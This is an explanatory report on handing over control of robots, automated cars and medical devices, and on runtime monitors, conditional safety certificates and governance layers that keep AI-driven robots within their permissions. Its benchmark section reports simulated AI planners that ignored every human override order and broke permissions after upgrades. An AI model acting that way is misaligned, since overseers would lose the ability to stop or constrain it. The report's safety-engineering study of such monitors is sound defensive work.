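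Testing alone is a slow way to establish reliability. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a person detector fails dangerously less than once in a million hours, the upper limit for PL d, a supplier would need about three million hours of representative operation without a dangerous failure. A fleet of 1,000 robots working 16 hours a day would take about six months to accumulate those hours. If the supplier then updates the network, the old hours are no longer direct evidence of the new version's reliability, so a fleet updated monthly would never finish the test.

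This is a good reason to keep learned software out of the safety function where possible, or to update it rarely. The supplier of the stockroom robot could improve the grasping network every week while leaving the scanner and the safety controller unchanged for years.

TR 5469 is a technical report and contains no requirements, so nobody can certify a product to it. ISO and IEC have been working on a successor, the TS 22440 series, with three parts covering requirements, guidance and examples of application. All three were still drafts in 2025, so manufacturers should check their current stage before relying on them. Publication alone would not create a presumption of conformity in the EU. According to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a separate request for standards on AI in machinery is planned.

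### A new commander for an unchanged machine

All these rules concern the machine or its software. Suppose the hospital lets a software agent run the stockroom robot at night. The agent logs in at the existing console with a valid account and sends ordinary orders for boxes within the stockroom. Nobody installs anything on the robot or changes a setting.

Handing a robot over to an agent is not a substantial modification, because nobody has modified the machine. Its software hasn't changed, so the five-year log of safety software gains no entry. If the robot has a learning person detector, the robot's record of safety decisions would show what the detector picked up, but not who sent the robot there. The agent also keeps the robot within its defined task and movement space. The rules on control positions and supervisors still apply, but they cover what a station can do and what a supervisor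 must be able to see. They don't require a new assessment when someone else takes over.

More generally, point 1.2.1 requires every control system to be designed so that reasonably foreseeable human errors during operation do not lead to hazardous situations. A supplier should therefore consider what happens if an inexperienced dispatcher gives a wrong order. But the supplier fulfils this duty when designing the robot, years before the hospital chooses who will command it. The duty refers to human errors, so a software agent's mistakes might instead fall under the separate rule on errors in the control system's logic, if the agent counts as part of the control system.

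The legal position could change if the hospital installed the same agent on the robot's own computer. That would be a digital modification, so someone would have to check whether it created a new hazard and what protection it needed. Either way, the agent would give the robot the same orders, and the clerks in the aisle would face much the same risks.

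## Handing over control in automated cars and medical devices

The Machinery Regulation's sections on control set out no procedure for passing command of a robot from one party to another, but the rules for automated cars include one for the car. The most detailed of these rules are in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping systems. These systems drive the car in its lane on a motorway without further input from the driver, who must stay ready to take over.

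Regulation No. 157 has applied since January 2021, and the UN treaty register lists 57 parties to it. The first version limited the system to 60 km/h, and the 2023 text raised the limit to 130 km/h. The times below come from the 2023 text. Manufacturers should check for later changes, because the Council of the EU lists the regulation among those up for amendment in June 2026.

### Switching the system on

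The system is off each time the driver starts the car. It becomes active only if the driver deliberately switches it on and seven conditions hold:

- The driver is in the seat with the belt fastened.
- The driver is available to take over.
- No failure affects the system's safety or function.
- The data recorder is working.
- The weather and the road allow the system to operate.
- The system has passed its self-check.
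- The car is on a road that bans pedestrians and cyclists and has a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

If any condition stops holding while the system is driving, the system must normally start handing back control immediately. The car therefore checks who is commanding it and where it is throughout the trip. A stockroom robot designed the same way would not enter the visitors' corridor, no matter who sent it there.

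### Checking that the driver is available

The system must begin a handover if the driver unbuckles the belt or is out of the seat for more than one second. It must also monitor whether the driver can respond, and treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two separate signs of availability in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls. If it finds the driver unavailable, it gives a warning, and it must begin a handover if the warning continues for 15 seconds.

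If a driver falls asleep just after giving both signs, the warning starts after 30 seconds in the slowest case, and the handover starts 15 seconds later. The car then waits at least another 10 seconds before it begins to stop. At 130 km/h, it travels about 2 km in those 55 seconds. A system that detects closed eyes could react much sooner, because the regulation allows it to treat the driver as unavailable at any time.

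### The transition demand

The system issues a *transition demand* to have the driver take over. It must do this as soon as it detects a failure or an unplanned event, such as roadworks. If the event is planned, such as the motorway exit, it must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver doesn't respond.

| Time since the demand began | What the system does |
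|---|---|
| 0 s | Signals by light and by sound or vibration, blocks films and other non-driving activities on the car's displays, and continues to drive |
| 4 s at the latest | Makes the warning stronger and, if the car is moving, adds one that the driver can feel |
| 10 s at the earliest | Begins to stop the car if the driver has not taken over |

At a steady 130 km/h, the car covers 361 metres in 10 seconds. Braking at 4 m/s², normally the hardest it should brake in this situation, takes another 163 metres. The demand that the driver take over must therefore begin at least 524 metres before an exit.

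The sensors of a car approved for that speed need to cover only 150 metres ahead. The system can't check the whole stretch of road in advance, so it has to keep driving properly while it waits for the driver to take over.

The 10 seconds are a minimum, so that the car does not begin to stop before the driver has had time to take over. A manufacturer may allow more time. If the car or the system fails severely, the car may begin to stop immediately.

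### What counts as taking over

A driver can respond to a demand to take over by grasping the steering wheel, but the system may then switch off only if it also confirms that the driver is attentive. For example, it can check that the driver is looking mainly at the road or the mirrors. The driver can also take over by steering, or by braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel. The system also has an off switch, which must be hard to press by accident and must work only when the driver has control of the steering.

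These rules require a person to accept control through a physical act that also shows some awareness. The remote operator of a stockroom robot, however, can accept control with a mouse click while looking at something else.

The driver doesn't have absolute priority. If the driver's input would cause an imminent collision, the system may weaken or ignore it. During an emergency manoeuvre, the system may also delay switching off until the danger has passed.

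Once the automated system is off, it must not switch automatically to a lesser function that continuously steers or controls speed. A driver who felt the car still steering itself could easily make the dangerous mistake of thinking that the automated system was still in charge. According to the European Union text on driver assistance systems, these systems support the driver but never replace them, so the driver stays responsible throughout.

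### If the driver does not respond

The car then performs a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, in which it turns on its hazard lights and stops in the safest place it can reach. That may be the hard shoulder or, if nowhere better is available, its own lane. A system approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during this manoeuvre.

The driver can still take over while the car is slowing. Otherwise the system switches off at the end, and the car may not move again without manual input. The driver can't reactivate the system until the engine has been switched off and on again.

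The stockroom robot has no such lock to prevent it from resuming its order after an emergency stop. The car's lock is fairly weak, because a tired driver can restart the engine and switch the system back on as soon as the availability check detects two signs that the driver is available.

### The record of who was driving

The car must have a recorder that stores each activation, deactivation, transition demand and minimum risk manoeuvre. For deactivations and transition demands, it also stores the cause, such as an override on the steering wheel or the driver leaving the seat. Each entry records the time to within a second and identifies the software in use. Investigators must be able to read the data after a serious crash.

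The required entries show whether the system or a person was driving, but not which person. That is usually enough in a car, because the police can ask who was in the driver's seat. If a stockroom robot injured someone while an operator was steering it from another building, the same entries would not show which of several people was the operator.

### Vehicles without a driver

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules are set out in two texts with largely the same technical content. Countries write Global Technical Regulation No. 26 into their own law. UN Regulation No. 185 lets countries recognise one another's approvals, but it is not yet in force. Under a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), governments have six months to object, and the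 regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do.

*The UN GTR for ADS*, a guide from the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the rules distinguish two kinds of automated driving. The first requires a *fallback user*, a person who takes over on request. The second has no such user, so the vehicle must reach a safe state, called a *mitigated risk condition*, by itself.

The new rules rely less on fixed tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented argument that the vehicle is safe, and monitoring in service. Japan's representative described them this way in a session report reproduced in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. This approach lets one text cover everything from a private car to a driverless bus, but it seems to have made the handover requirements less exact.

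By October, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council had proposed several changes, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. They point out that the text does not clearly define when a system-initiated handover begins. They want warnings that grow stronger, an automatic end to non-driving activities, and a safe stop if the person isn't suitably engaged when the time runs out. No. 157 already includes a version of all three measures.

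Other proposals go further than No. 157 by having the system reduce its control gradually as the person takes over and allowing it to increase its control again if the vehicle begins to respond unsafely. To count as suitably engaged, the person would also have to be in a physical position to drive and have responded appropriately to the transfer.

When a driverless car has no fallback user, it matters more who else may take control. The same group worries that readers could take the current wording to mean that the car must always begin handing over control when a passenger asks. Its amendment would allow the car to begin a handover only if it could establish that the passenger was available to drive.

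Draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let a "road safety agent", such as a police officer, drive an automated vehicle manually after a collision. Under the draft global regulation, the vehicle would also stay where it was after a crash unless such an agent directed it otherwise. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the US car industry, objected that help can take a long time to arrive in some places.

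Remote help is still unsettled. A British paper from October, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, separates four kinds:

- **Remote termination** disables automated driving until someone lifts the ban.
- **Remote fleet management** means watching the vehicle without driving it.
- **Remote assistance** gives the system information while it continues to drive.
- **Remote driving** means that a person elsewhere drives the vehicle.

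The paper suggests that new requirements may be needed for vehicles when expected remote support doesn't arrive. The stockroom robot has the same problem when it gets stuck at night and nobody answers its alert. Any amendments may take a while, since the group responsible for them has until January 2029 to deliver drafts.

### Surgical robots

A surgical robot may be holding a blood vessel closed when something goes wrong, so letting go could be worse than carrying on. Standards for medical electrical equipment therefore protect basic safety and *essential performance*, which is what the device must continue to do because losing it would put the patient at unacceptable risk.

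The standard for surgical robots, IEC 80601-2-77, was published in July 2019 and uses the term "robotically assisted surgical equipment" (IEC, 2019). According to *Safety of Surgical Robots and IEC 80601-2-77* (Chinzei, 2019), the term is meant to cover a wide variety of mechanical structures, control algorithms, user interfaces and operations. A standard that broad is unlikely to prescribe one handover procedure for all of them, and its published scope mentions none. An amendment followed in November 2023, and a new draft is out for comment (IEC, 2026), so manufacturers should check the current clauses on control.

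Many surgical robots copy the surgeon's hand movements, so control passes mainly between people. On the da Vinci system, two surgeons at separate consoles can pass control of the instruments to each other during an operation. A sensor also detects whether the surgeon's head is in the viewer, and the instruments hold still when it isn't. This resembles the car's check on the driver's gaze, except that the robot can wait in place for as long as the patient's condition allows.

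### Closed-loop controllers

A *physiologic closed-loop controller* measures something in the patient's body and adjusts the treatment automatically. An automated insulin pump, for example, reads the patient's glucose level and changes the dose. IEC 60601-1-10, the standard for developing such controllers, deals with the transfer of control largely through a *fallback mode*, which the device enters when it can no longer regulate the treatment safely. The manufacturer works out the details for each device, because a safe fallback for an insulin pump would make no sense for a ventilator.

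Medtronic's MiniMed 670G insulin pump gives up automatic control in stages. If its glucose readings become unreliable, it stops adjusting the dose and delivers insulin at a fixed, cautious rate for up to 90 minutes. If the problem persists, the pump returns to the rates that the patient and doctor programmed earlier.

The device can fall back to a preset dose without anyone accepting control, so this works even when the patient is asleep. Someone chose that dose in advance, with medical advice. The fallback is only temporary, because the patient still has to deal with whatever triggered it, and the preset dose can become wrong if the patient eats or exercises.

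### Software changes approved in advance

A new software version can also change who or what is in control. In the United States, a manufacturer may need new clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it significantly changes a medical device. Getting clearance each time would be slow for software that its makers retrain every few months. Since December 2022, the law has let the FDA approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application.

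The FDA's guidance for devices with AI asks for three parts:

1. A description of the planned changes, specific enough for the FDA to review.
2. A protocol for making them. It covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how updates will reach users.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, both one by one and together.

If a new version fails a test in the protocol, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. The changes must also keep the device within its intended use. For example, a manufacturer could use a plan to adapt a program that detects strokes on brain scans to images from another make of scanner, but not to make it diagnose tumours.

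A similar plan for the stockroom robot could have covered soft bags from the start. It might allow bags up to 1 kg, require 5,000 test grasps with no more than five drops, and keep the speed and force limits unchanged. The plan could not include the corridor, because working among visitors is a different use.

The EU's Machinery Regulation also allows for changes that the manufacturer planned, but most robot makers decide for themselves whether an update qualifies. The FDA instead reviews the plan before anyone relies on it. This is stricter but requires a regulator with enough staff to read every plan, and machinery law has no equivalent for ordinary robots.

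### Five points of comparison

The table compares the transfer of control in a car, in one medical device, and in industrial and service robots under the Machinery Regulation.

| | Car under No. 157 | MiniMed 670G pump | Robots under the Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A planned event, a failure, or an activation condition that no longer holds | Unreliable readings or a fault | An alert that the supervisor must intervene |
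| **Acceptance** | The driver takes the controls, with a check on attention | None needed | Using one station blocks the others, with no set confirmation |
| **Time limit** | At least 10 s for the driver to respond | Up to 90 minutes at the fixed rate | None for a person to respond |
| **Fallback** | A stop in the safest place within reach | A preset dose | Usually a stop |
| **Record** | Each transfer, with its time and the software in use | Exits from automatic mode | Software changes and some safety decisions, but not who had command |

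ISO 10218-2's conditions for activating remote control may narrow the gap for industrial robots. For robots, acceptance and record are the weakest rows.

### Why the rules may not carry over

UN Regulation No. 157 can be so exact because it deals with one known person. The driver sits in a fixed seat in front of a camera, holds a licence, and is the only person who can take over. A hospital robot's next commander might be a clerk in the aisle, an operator in another building or a software agent, which could not be checked for blinking. The robot would first have to find out who was available, and then whether that person knew how to operate it.

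The car also has only one task, on one type of road. Lawmakers could define that road in a sentence because motorways are similar everywhere. But corridors differ between hospitals, and whether a robot may use one can depend on its load or the time of day. Someone at the hospital would therefore have to write the activation conditions, and could get them wrong.

A robot on wheels can usually wait, so copying the car's 10 seconds could do harm by hurrying an operator who needs a minute to study the cameras. Some robots are closer to the medical devices. A humanoid walking with a heavy box, or an arm holding a part above a worker, needs a fallback that keeps the robot active, and the designer has to choose it in advance.

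Cars and robots are also assessed differently. Under No. 157, an outside technical service tests how the car handles a transfer before an authority approves the model, and the manufacturer then sells thousands of identical cars. An integrator may build a robot application only once and assess it without outside help, so integrators need requirements they can check themselves. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation made a similar point about US carmakers, which certify their own vehicles. It complained that the new global rules require cars to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" but don't define a baseline for measuring this.

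These differences don't justify leaving out acceptance or the record. A robot could require a confirmation and log each transfer, much as a car does. However, the hospital would need to give each operator a separate login, which a car doesn't need because it has only one driver's seat.

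## Proposals for checking authority while the robot runs

Several proposals would have a robot check, while it runs, whether an order still fits its risk assessment. Engineers would still do the assessment in advance, but the robot would test whether the conditions on which the assessment was based still hold.

### Runtime assurance

*Runtime assurance* lets a machine use software that nobody has fully verified, while simpler, verified software monitors it and takes control when necessary. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who helped write the aviation standard on the subject, trace the idea to the *Simplex architecture* of 1998 in their paper *ASTM F3269*.

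That standard comes from ASTM International, a US standards organisation. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), or F3269-21, is mainly for unmanned aircraft. It calls the unverified software the *complex function* and surrounds it with four verified parts:

| Part | What it does | In the stockroom robot |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Gives the normal commands | Navigation software |
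| Input manager | Checks data before the other verified parts use them | Compares the position read from floor markers with the movement of the wheels |
| Safety monitor | Detects misbehaviour and selects the source of commands | Compares the position with the edge of the permitted area |
| Recovery function | Gives verified commands that keep the machine safe | Brakes and holds the base still |
| Switch | Passes on commands from the selected source | Connects the navigation software or the brake controller to the motors |

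The switch must pass on commands from exactly one source at all times. This resembles single-point-of-control, except that a monitor selects the source.

The machine must never cross the *predefined bound*. The monitor takes over at the *trigger threshold*, which lies inside the bound and leaves room to recover. Suppose the bound is the doorway to the visitors' corridor. At 0.5 m/s, the robot's base needs 0.23 m to stop, so with 0.10 m added for position errors, the monitor must take over 0.33 m before the doorway. At 1.5 m/s, it must take over 1.53 m before the doorway. The threshold can move with the robot's speed, but the designer must decide in advance how it moves.

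The monitor may return control to the complex function when that function behaves acceptably again. In this example, the navigation software would still have the dispatcher's order, so if the recovery function backed the robot away from the doorway, the navigation software would drive it at the doorway again. ASTM advises designers to prevent control from switching back and forth frequently like this, and accepts that returning control is sometimes undesirable. The supplier could make the robot drop its order whenever the monitor takes over.

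A person can also be the complex function. ASTM's example is a system the US Air Force uses on F-16s to stop them from flying into the ground. The pilot flies until impact is imminent, then an autopilot takes over, steers away from the ground and hands back control. In ASTM's summary, the handback depends on whether the aircraft is heading clear of the terrain, whereas under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars, it depends on whether the driver is attentive.

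Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German feasibility study of a cargo drone that may fly only over unpopulated areas. If the drone leaves its permitted area, a monitor ends the flight before it can reach people on the ground. The drone's low risk rating depends on where it flies, so the monitor keeps that rating valid as well as protecting the aircraft.

A less drastic form of runtime assurance corrects individual commands instead of replacing the controller that issues them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, combines both methods. A *shield* restricts or modifies an action that would break a constraint, and a switch gives authority to a verified controller if the assumptions behind the learned one stop holding.

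### Where the monitor and the fallback both work

Runtime assurance protects a machine only where the monitor can detect a problem and a recovery function can deal with it. ASTM expresses this *coverage* as a formula:

Coverage = (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …)

Each R is the set of situations that one recovery function can handle, and each M is the set in which one monitor can detect misbehaviour. Suppose floor markers let the monitor locate the stockroom robot in the aisles and at the hatch, but not in the loading bay. Stopping is safe in the aisles and the loading bay, but at the hatch it could leave the arm under a fire shutter. Coverage then includes only the aisles, where the monitor can locate the robot and stopping is safe.

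The designer must ensure that the system operates only within its coverage. Nagarajan and colleagues write that the designer can deal with a gap by developing another monitor or recovery function, or by forbidding operation there. For the stockroom robot, the first option could mean adding a second set of markers in the loading bay and a recovery function that withdraws the arm from the hatch before the robot stops.

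One aim of the 2021 edition is to let developers upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. But ASTM also tells designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed complex function. Such a design can leave a robot safe but braking at the doorway too often to be of much use.

### Conditional safety certificates

A *conditional safety certificate*, or ConSert, contains several safety guarantees, each with its own conditions. Experts prepare the guarantees at design time, and during operation the machine determines which ones apply.

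The computer scientist John Rushby proposed in 2007 that machines could complete part of their certification "just in time", according to *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2015). ConSerts followed in 2013. *WAP* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2021; first published in 2015) explains them with a tractor that pulls a baler, a machine that rolls cut grass into bales. The baler takes control of the tractor's speed and steering. At the time, this worked only for pairs of machines whose makers had analysed them together, because there were too many possible combinations to analyse them all.

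A certificate for the baler can have two kinds of condition. A *demand* is a safety property that another machine must guarantee, such as the reliability of the tractor's speed control. *Runtime evidence* is any yes-or-no check made during operation, such as whether the tractor is in a certain area. A logical formula connects the conditions to each guarantee.

One hazard is that the tractor starts moving by itself while it should be standing still. Near houses, where bystanders are present for 1 to 10 per cent of the operating time, the farm machinery standard leads to AgPL d, the agricultural version of PL d. In remote fields, where people are present for less than 1 per cent of the time, AgPL c is enough. The certificate therefore has three levels:

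1. With high-integrity functions, the baler may use full automation anywhere.
2. With medium-integrity functions, it may use full automation only in certain areas.
3. By default, it may not steer automatically or move off from standstill.

When the driver connects the machines, each one checks its own conditions and passes its guarantees to the machine that depends on it. The baler then grants the best level whose conditions hold. The baler is only an illustration, but work on the method has continued. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024) lists a report on practical experience with ConSerts on microcontrollers and in the cloud.

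### A certificate for the visitors' corridor

The supplier of the stockroom robot could prepare a similar certificate. Suppose the supplier has assessed the corridor in advance, both open and closed to visitors, and found that the function that detects people must meet PL e when visitors are allowed in and PL d when only staff are.

| Level | What the robot may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cross the corridor among visitors at up to 0.3 m/s | Person detection at PL e; supervisor's console active |
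| 2 | Cross the closed corridor at up to 0.5 m/s | Person detection at PL d; outer doors locked; a porter has confirmed that only staff are inside; supervisor's console active |
| 3 | Work in the stockroom | Person detection at PL d; robot inside the stockroom |
| 4 | Stand still | None |

The robot's scanner meets PL d. At 3 p.m., the dispatcher orders a delivery to a ward. Level 1 fails because of the scanner, and level 2 fails because the doors are open. Level 3 is the best level that holds, so the robot does not leave the stockroom, whether or not the dispatcher knows that driving in the corridor is a new use. At 10 p.m., the doors are locked and a porter has given confirmation, so level 2 holds and the robot may leave.

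The robot has to keep checking its authority as it travels. A 40-metre corridor takes 80 seconds at 0.5 m/s, and someone could unlock a door in that time. Level 2 would then fail, and level 3 applies only in the stockroom, so the robot would have to fall back on its default and stand still. The default therefore needs to be something the robot can do anywhere. If stopping in front of a fire door would be dangerous, the supplier needs another fallback there, as runtime assurance requires.

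The certificate does not include an assessment of the corridor, but the supplier did consider it. Otherwise, levels 1 and 2 would not exist, and the robot would stay in the stockroom at all hours.

### A governance layer for robots that plan their own actions

For robots whose AI chooses its own actions, *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a *governance layer* between the AI and the motors. The AI can only request a skill, such as grasping. Each skill's description lists the permissions it needs, its risk level, the environments it suits and how to undo it.

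The governance layer first checks whether the robot may use the skill. It then compares the request with its policy and allows it, modifies it, denies it or refers it to a person. For example, it could allow a grasp near people but lower the force. While the robot acts, a *watcher* monitors for violations, and a recovery manager decides whether to retry, undo the action or stop. The layer also logs requests and decisions. An *environment profile* selects the rules, so the same robot can follow stricter rules around people.

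The study tested this only in simulation, with a robot arm on a mobile base, much like the stockroom robot. It ran 1,000 randomised trials for each method. In half, the robot attempted an unauthorised action, and in the rest, something went wrong during an authorised action, such as too much force or a person coming close.

| Method | Unauthorised actions blocked | Violations detected during action | Successful recoveries |
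|---|---|---|---|
| No governance | 0% | 0% | 33.4% |
| Fixed rules before the action | 59.5% | 0% | 46.0% |
| Safety checks inside each skill | 59.5% | 35.1% | 58.0% |
| Filter modelled on AutoRT | 96.2% | 0% | 32.0% |
| Filter modelled on RoboGuard | 96.2% | 0% | 38.3% |
| Full governance layer | 96.2% | 61.3% | 90.7% |

AutoRT and RoboGuard, earlier systems that check a robot's plan before it acts, blocked unauthorised actions as well as the new layer did, so the layer's benefit comes after the robot starts moving. After a violation, the robot continued unsafely 22.2 per cent of the time with the layer and every time with AutoRT or RoboGuard.

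The detection figure is weak evidence about real sensors, because the simulation took the probability of detection as an input. The four environment profiles used 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, which average 0.6, so a result near 60 per cent was almost certain. To address this, Qin and colleagues varied the input from 0 to 1, which raised detection from 0 to 96.4 per cent. These results show how the layer responds to a better detector, but do not establish how well a detector would work in a stockroom.

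The layer detected only 24.8 per cent of cases in which a person came too close, mainly because only the profile for shared spaces is designed to monitor proximity. Whoever selects the profile therefore also decides whether the robot reacts to people, and even a perfect detector would not help if the hospital left the robot in the wrong profile.

The study also proves that no request can reach the motors without passing both checks. The proof assumes that the layer is the only path to the motors, and doesn't show that the checks are correct. In one set of 1,000 trials, the layer let through 17 of 507 unauthorised actions. It rejected no legitimate ones, but Qin and colleagues expect false rejections in practice, where the line between permitted and forbidden actions is less clear.

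The paper acknowledges that its method doesn't suit every robot. Some AI models turn camera images directly into movements, without requesting separate skills that a governance layer could check. For these, the paper suggests limiting speed and working space instead, or adding a planner that requests skills from the model.

### A benchmark for upgrades, recovery and human override

*EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) measures whether a robot stays within its permissions while doing a task. In one of its examples, a kitchen robot can't find a mug and opens a cupboard that requires a supervisor's approval. Most robot benchmarks would score this as a success because they measure whether the robot completes its task.

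The benchmark was also tested only in simulated homes. The study compared four planners in 125 scenarios, with 25 each on unauthorised actions, changing conditions, recovery, upgrades and human override. One planner had a governance filter, and another pursued only the task. The other two imitated SayCan, in which a language model picks a robot's actions, and Code as Policies, in which the model writes code for them.

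| Design | Tasks completed | Upgrades detected | Permission violations after an upgrade | Override orders obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-only planner | 89.6% | 40% | 50% | 0% |
| SayCan-style | 89.6% | 68% | 28% | 0% |
| Code-as-Policies-style | 88.0% | 40% | 46.7% | 40% |
| Planner with governance filter | 69.6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The three designs without a filter completed almost the same share of tasks, although they differed widely in how they handled permissions. Adding the filter lowered task success by about 20 percentage points. Part of that drop reflects correct behavior, because a robot that obeys an order to stop will not finish its task. Upgrades remained difficult even with the filter. The planner detected every upgrade but scored only 0.32 out of 1 for adapting its plan to the new permissions.

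All four designs scored close to 1 on recovery. Qin and colleagues conclude that their recovery scenarios were too easy and suggest adding chains of faults in which a careless retry would break a rule.

The benchmark may favour the filter because it rewards the features the filter contains, which are a permission checker, a version checker and a log. The study therefore includes imitations of two designs that other groups developed for other purposes. Both scored higher overall than the task-only planner, so the benchmark can detect differences between designs that have no filter. But the imitations are simplified, and the same team wrote both the benchmark and the tables that define what is permitted. The team plans to have independent experts check these tables.

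The experiment did not cover fleets or *policy portability*, which is whether rules that are valid in one setting remain valid in another. The dispatcher's order to enter the corridor raises the portability problem. No one has shown that robots with high scores cause fewer accidents.

### Permission that a robot can lose

ARC, Eide and Holt's scheme, ties each permission to one robot, one class of task and one site. It works over weeks instead of seconds and has three layers: an AI laboratory or benchmark group tests the model, an independent body certifies the complete robot, and the site operator authorises the task together with a named responsible person.

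A permission starts as provisional and becomes "earned" after enough supervised work. If the robot later falls below the required performance, the scheme automatically suspends the permission and lowers the robot's autonomy by one level. It also automatically suspends the permission after a near miss or minor injury, and it revokes the permission after any harm to a vulnerable person. Robots that learn on site have a lower maximum level of autonomy than robots whose software stays fixed.

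When something unexpected happens, the robot would have to follow five steps in order: secure what it is holding, announce its status, withdraw to a safe position, notify the responsible person and wait. The fourth step would specify whom to alert, which the Machinery Regulation's control rules do not.

Nobody has tested ARC on robots or in simulation. Eide and Holt give the invented example of a robot that delivers meals in a care home. The robot scores 720 for coping with unfamiliar situations, below an illustrative minimum of 750, so it may start only under supervision. They call the scheme a proposal for testing and say that the software for monitoring learning robots still needs to be specified.

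ARC might not keep the stockroom robot out of the corridor. If the hospital defined the site as the whole building and the task as delivering supplies, the permission would cover the dispatcher's order. To prevent this, the hospital would have to define the site as the stockroom, and something in the robot would have to keep it from leaving that room.

### When the monitor is itself a safety function

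If a risk assessment relies on a monitor to keep the robot out of the corridor, the monitor is a safety function and needs a PL or SIL. Aviation has a similar rule. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the verified parts must have the same assurance level that the complex function would have needed without them.

The evidence for the governance layer falls far short of this. Suppose a person steps into the robot's path once an hour and every missed detection counts as a dangerous failure. To meet PL d, the watcher would have to miss fewer than one person in a million. Even at its highest setting in the simulation, it missed 3.6 per cent of violations. Qin and colleagues don't present the layer as a certified safety function, and they call for redundancy, formal verification of the policy rules and a watchdog for the layer itself. If the layer crashes, their design halts all actions, though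 they warn that this can cause failures when timing is critical. Timing would be critical for a humanoid in mid-stride, for example.

Researchers disagree about how much of the fallback needs verification. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two approaches. The first is to verify the backup controller, the monitor and the switching logic thoroughly in advance. The second is to make no assumptions about the backup controller, because the system checks its planned path during operation and can always return to the last path it found safe. This needs less work on the controller but depends heavily on the check. For the stockroom robot, that check would have to account for a trolley someone has just left in the aisle.

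The reliability requirement is much easier to meet for a monitor that can only refuse. The same is true of speed caps, which ordinary software may lower but not raise by itself. If the monitor fails, a validated outer bound, such as a locked door, still keeps the robot in the stockroom. A monitor that opens the corridor at night removes that protection, so every signal it uses to decide must meet the reliability requirement. The hospital could therefore add refusals soon and cheaply, while conditional access would need a full safety design.

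### Whether the robot can detect the conditions

A certificate is only as reliable as the evidence that its conditions are met. Schneider and colleagues suggest using satellite positioning and a map to tell a remote field from one near houses. They concede that this mechanism "needs to be safe in its own right", but assume in their example that this is achievable. They also list uncertainty and incomplete observation during operation as open problems.

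A switch can reliably detect that the corridor's outer doors are locked, but safety depends on only staff being inside. A patient may have left a ward after the porter looked, and the scanner can't distinguish patients from staff. The supplier could add sensors to the ward doors or do the risk assessment on the assumption that patients may be in the corridor at any hour. The second option requires PL e and a slower robot, but it removes the condition that is hardest to check.

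ASTM's input manager can catch some bad evidence, for example when the markers place the robot in an aisle but the wheels have turned far enough to reach the corridor. It can't supply evidence that no sensor collects, such as the presence of the patient, which the door switch doesn't detect.

### Who answers for a certificate

A more basic objection is that certification requires judgement, which a robot can't exercise while it works. ConSerts largely avoid this problem because the robot only evaluates a formula. Schneider and colleagues want safety experts, independent organisations or authorised bodies to issue each certificate after a strict manual check of the safety argument. *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* (2014) likewise presents certification during operation as an addition to traditional certification, for robots that learn new tasks after delivery.

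Other proposals would have the machine do more of the safety assessment itself. *Towards the adoption of model-based engineering for the development of safety-critical systems* (2021) argues that machines which form new combinations in service need automated safety analysis during operation. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019) proposes that a system carry its own safety argument and recertify it when the underlying models change. Unlike a ConSert, these methods could deal with combinations that nobody foresaw. But letting the machine set itself new safety limits would be hard to reconcile with the Machinery Regulation, under which the manufacturer sets those limits in the risk assessment. A ConSert fits that rule better because the robot only chooses among limits that the manufacturer has set.

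Responsibility is still hard to assign when several companies contribute. In the tractor example, Schneider and colleagues assume an industry agreement under which the baling application's manufacturer is responsible for the whole combination. The hospital's certificate depends on a door switch from another company. Without a similar agreement, the robot's supplier and the door company could each blame the other for a wrong signal. A supplier offering night-time access should therefore specify the door switch and test it as part of the application.

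If the hospital writes the certificate itself after buying the robot, connecting the door switch to the safety controller could count as a substantial modification and make the hospital the manufacturer.

The 2026 proposals give only partial answers. Qin and colleagues expect engineers and safety officers to write the policies, partly from standards such as ISO 10218 and ISO 13482, and to refine them using the robot's logs. They acknowledge that poor policies will produce poor governance even if the layer works well. ARC names a responsible person for each permission but, by design, does not specify who may issue and revoke its certificates.

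### Work by standards committees

F3269 is the furthest along of these efforts. ASTM's committee on unmanned aircraft published the first edition in 2017 and a second in November 2021, which ASTM lists as active. A robot maker could borrow the standard's architecture, but following an aviation standard creates no presumption of conformity under EU machinery law.

Eide and Holt point to three IEEE projects on robots and AI agents. IEEE approved work on P2940, on measuring robot agility, in September 2020; P3704, on evaluating the abilities of AI-controlled robots, in 2024; and P3777, on benchmarks for AI agents, in December 2025. All three concern what a system can do. Eide and Holt say that none addresses whether a particular robot is allowed to do a particular task at a particular site.

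Their own document on earned autonomy carries the label "committee draft", but it comes from their company, not a recognised standards body. The company accepted comments until 30 November 2026 and hopes that IEEE or ISO will eventually take up the document.
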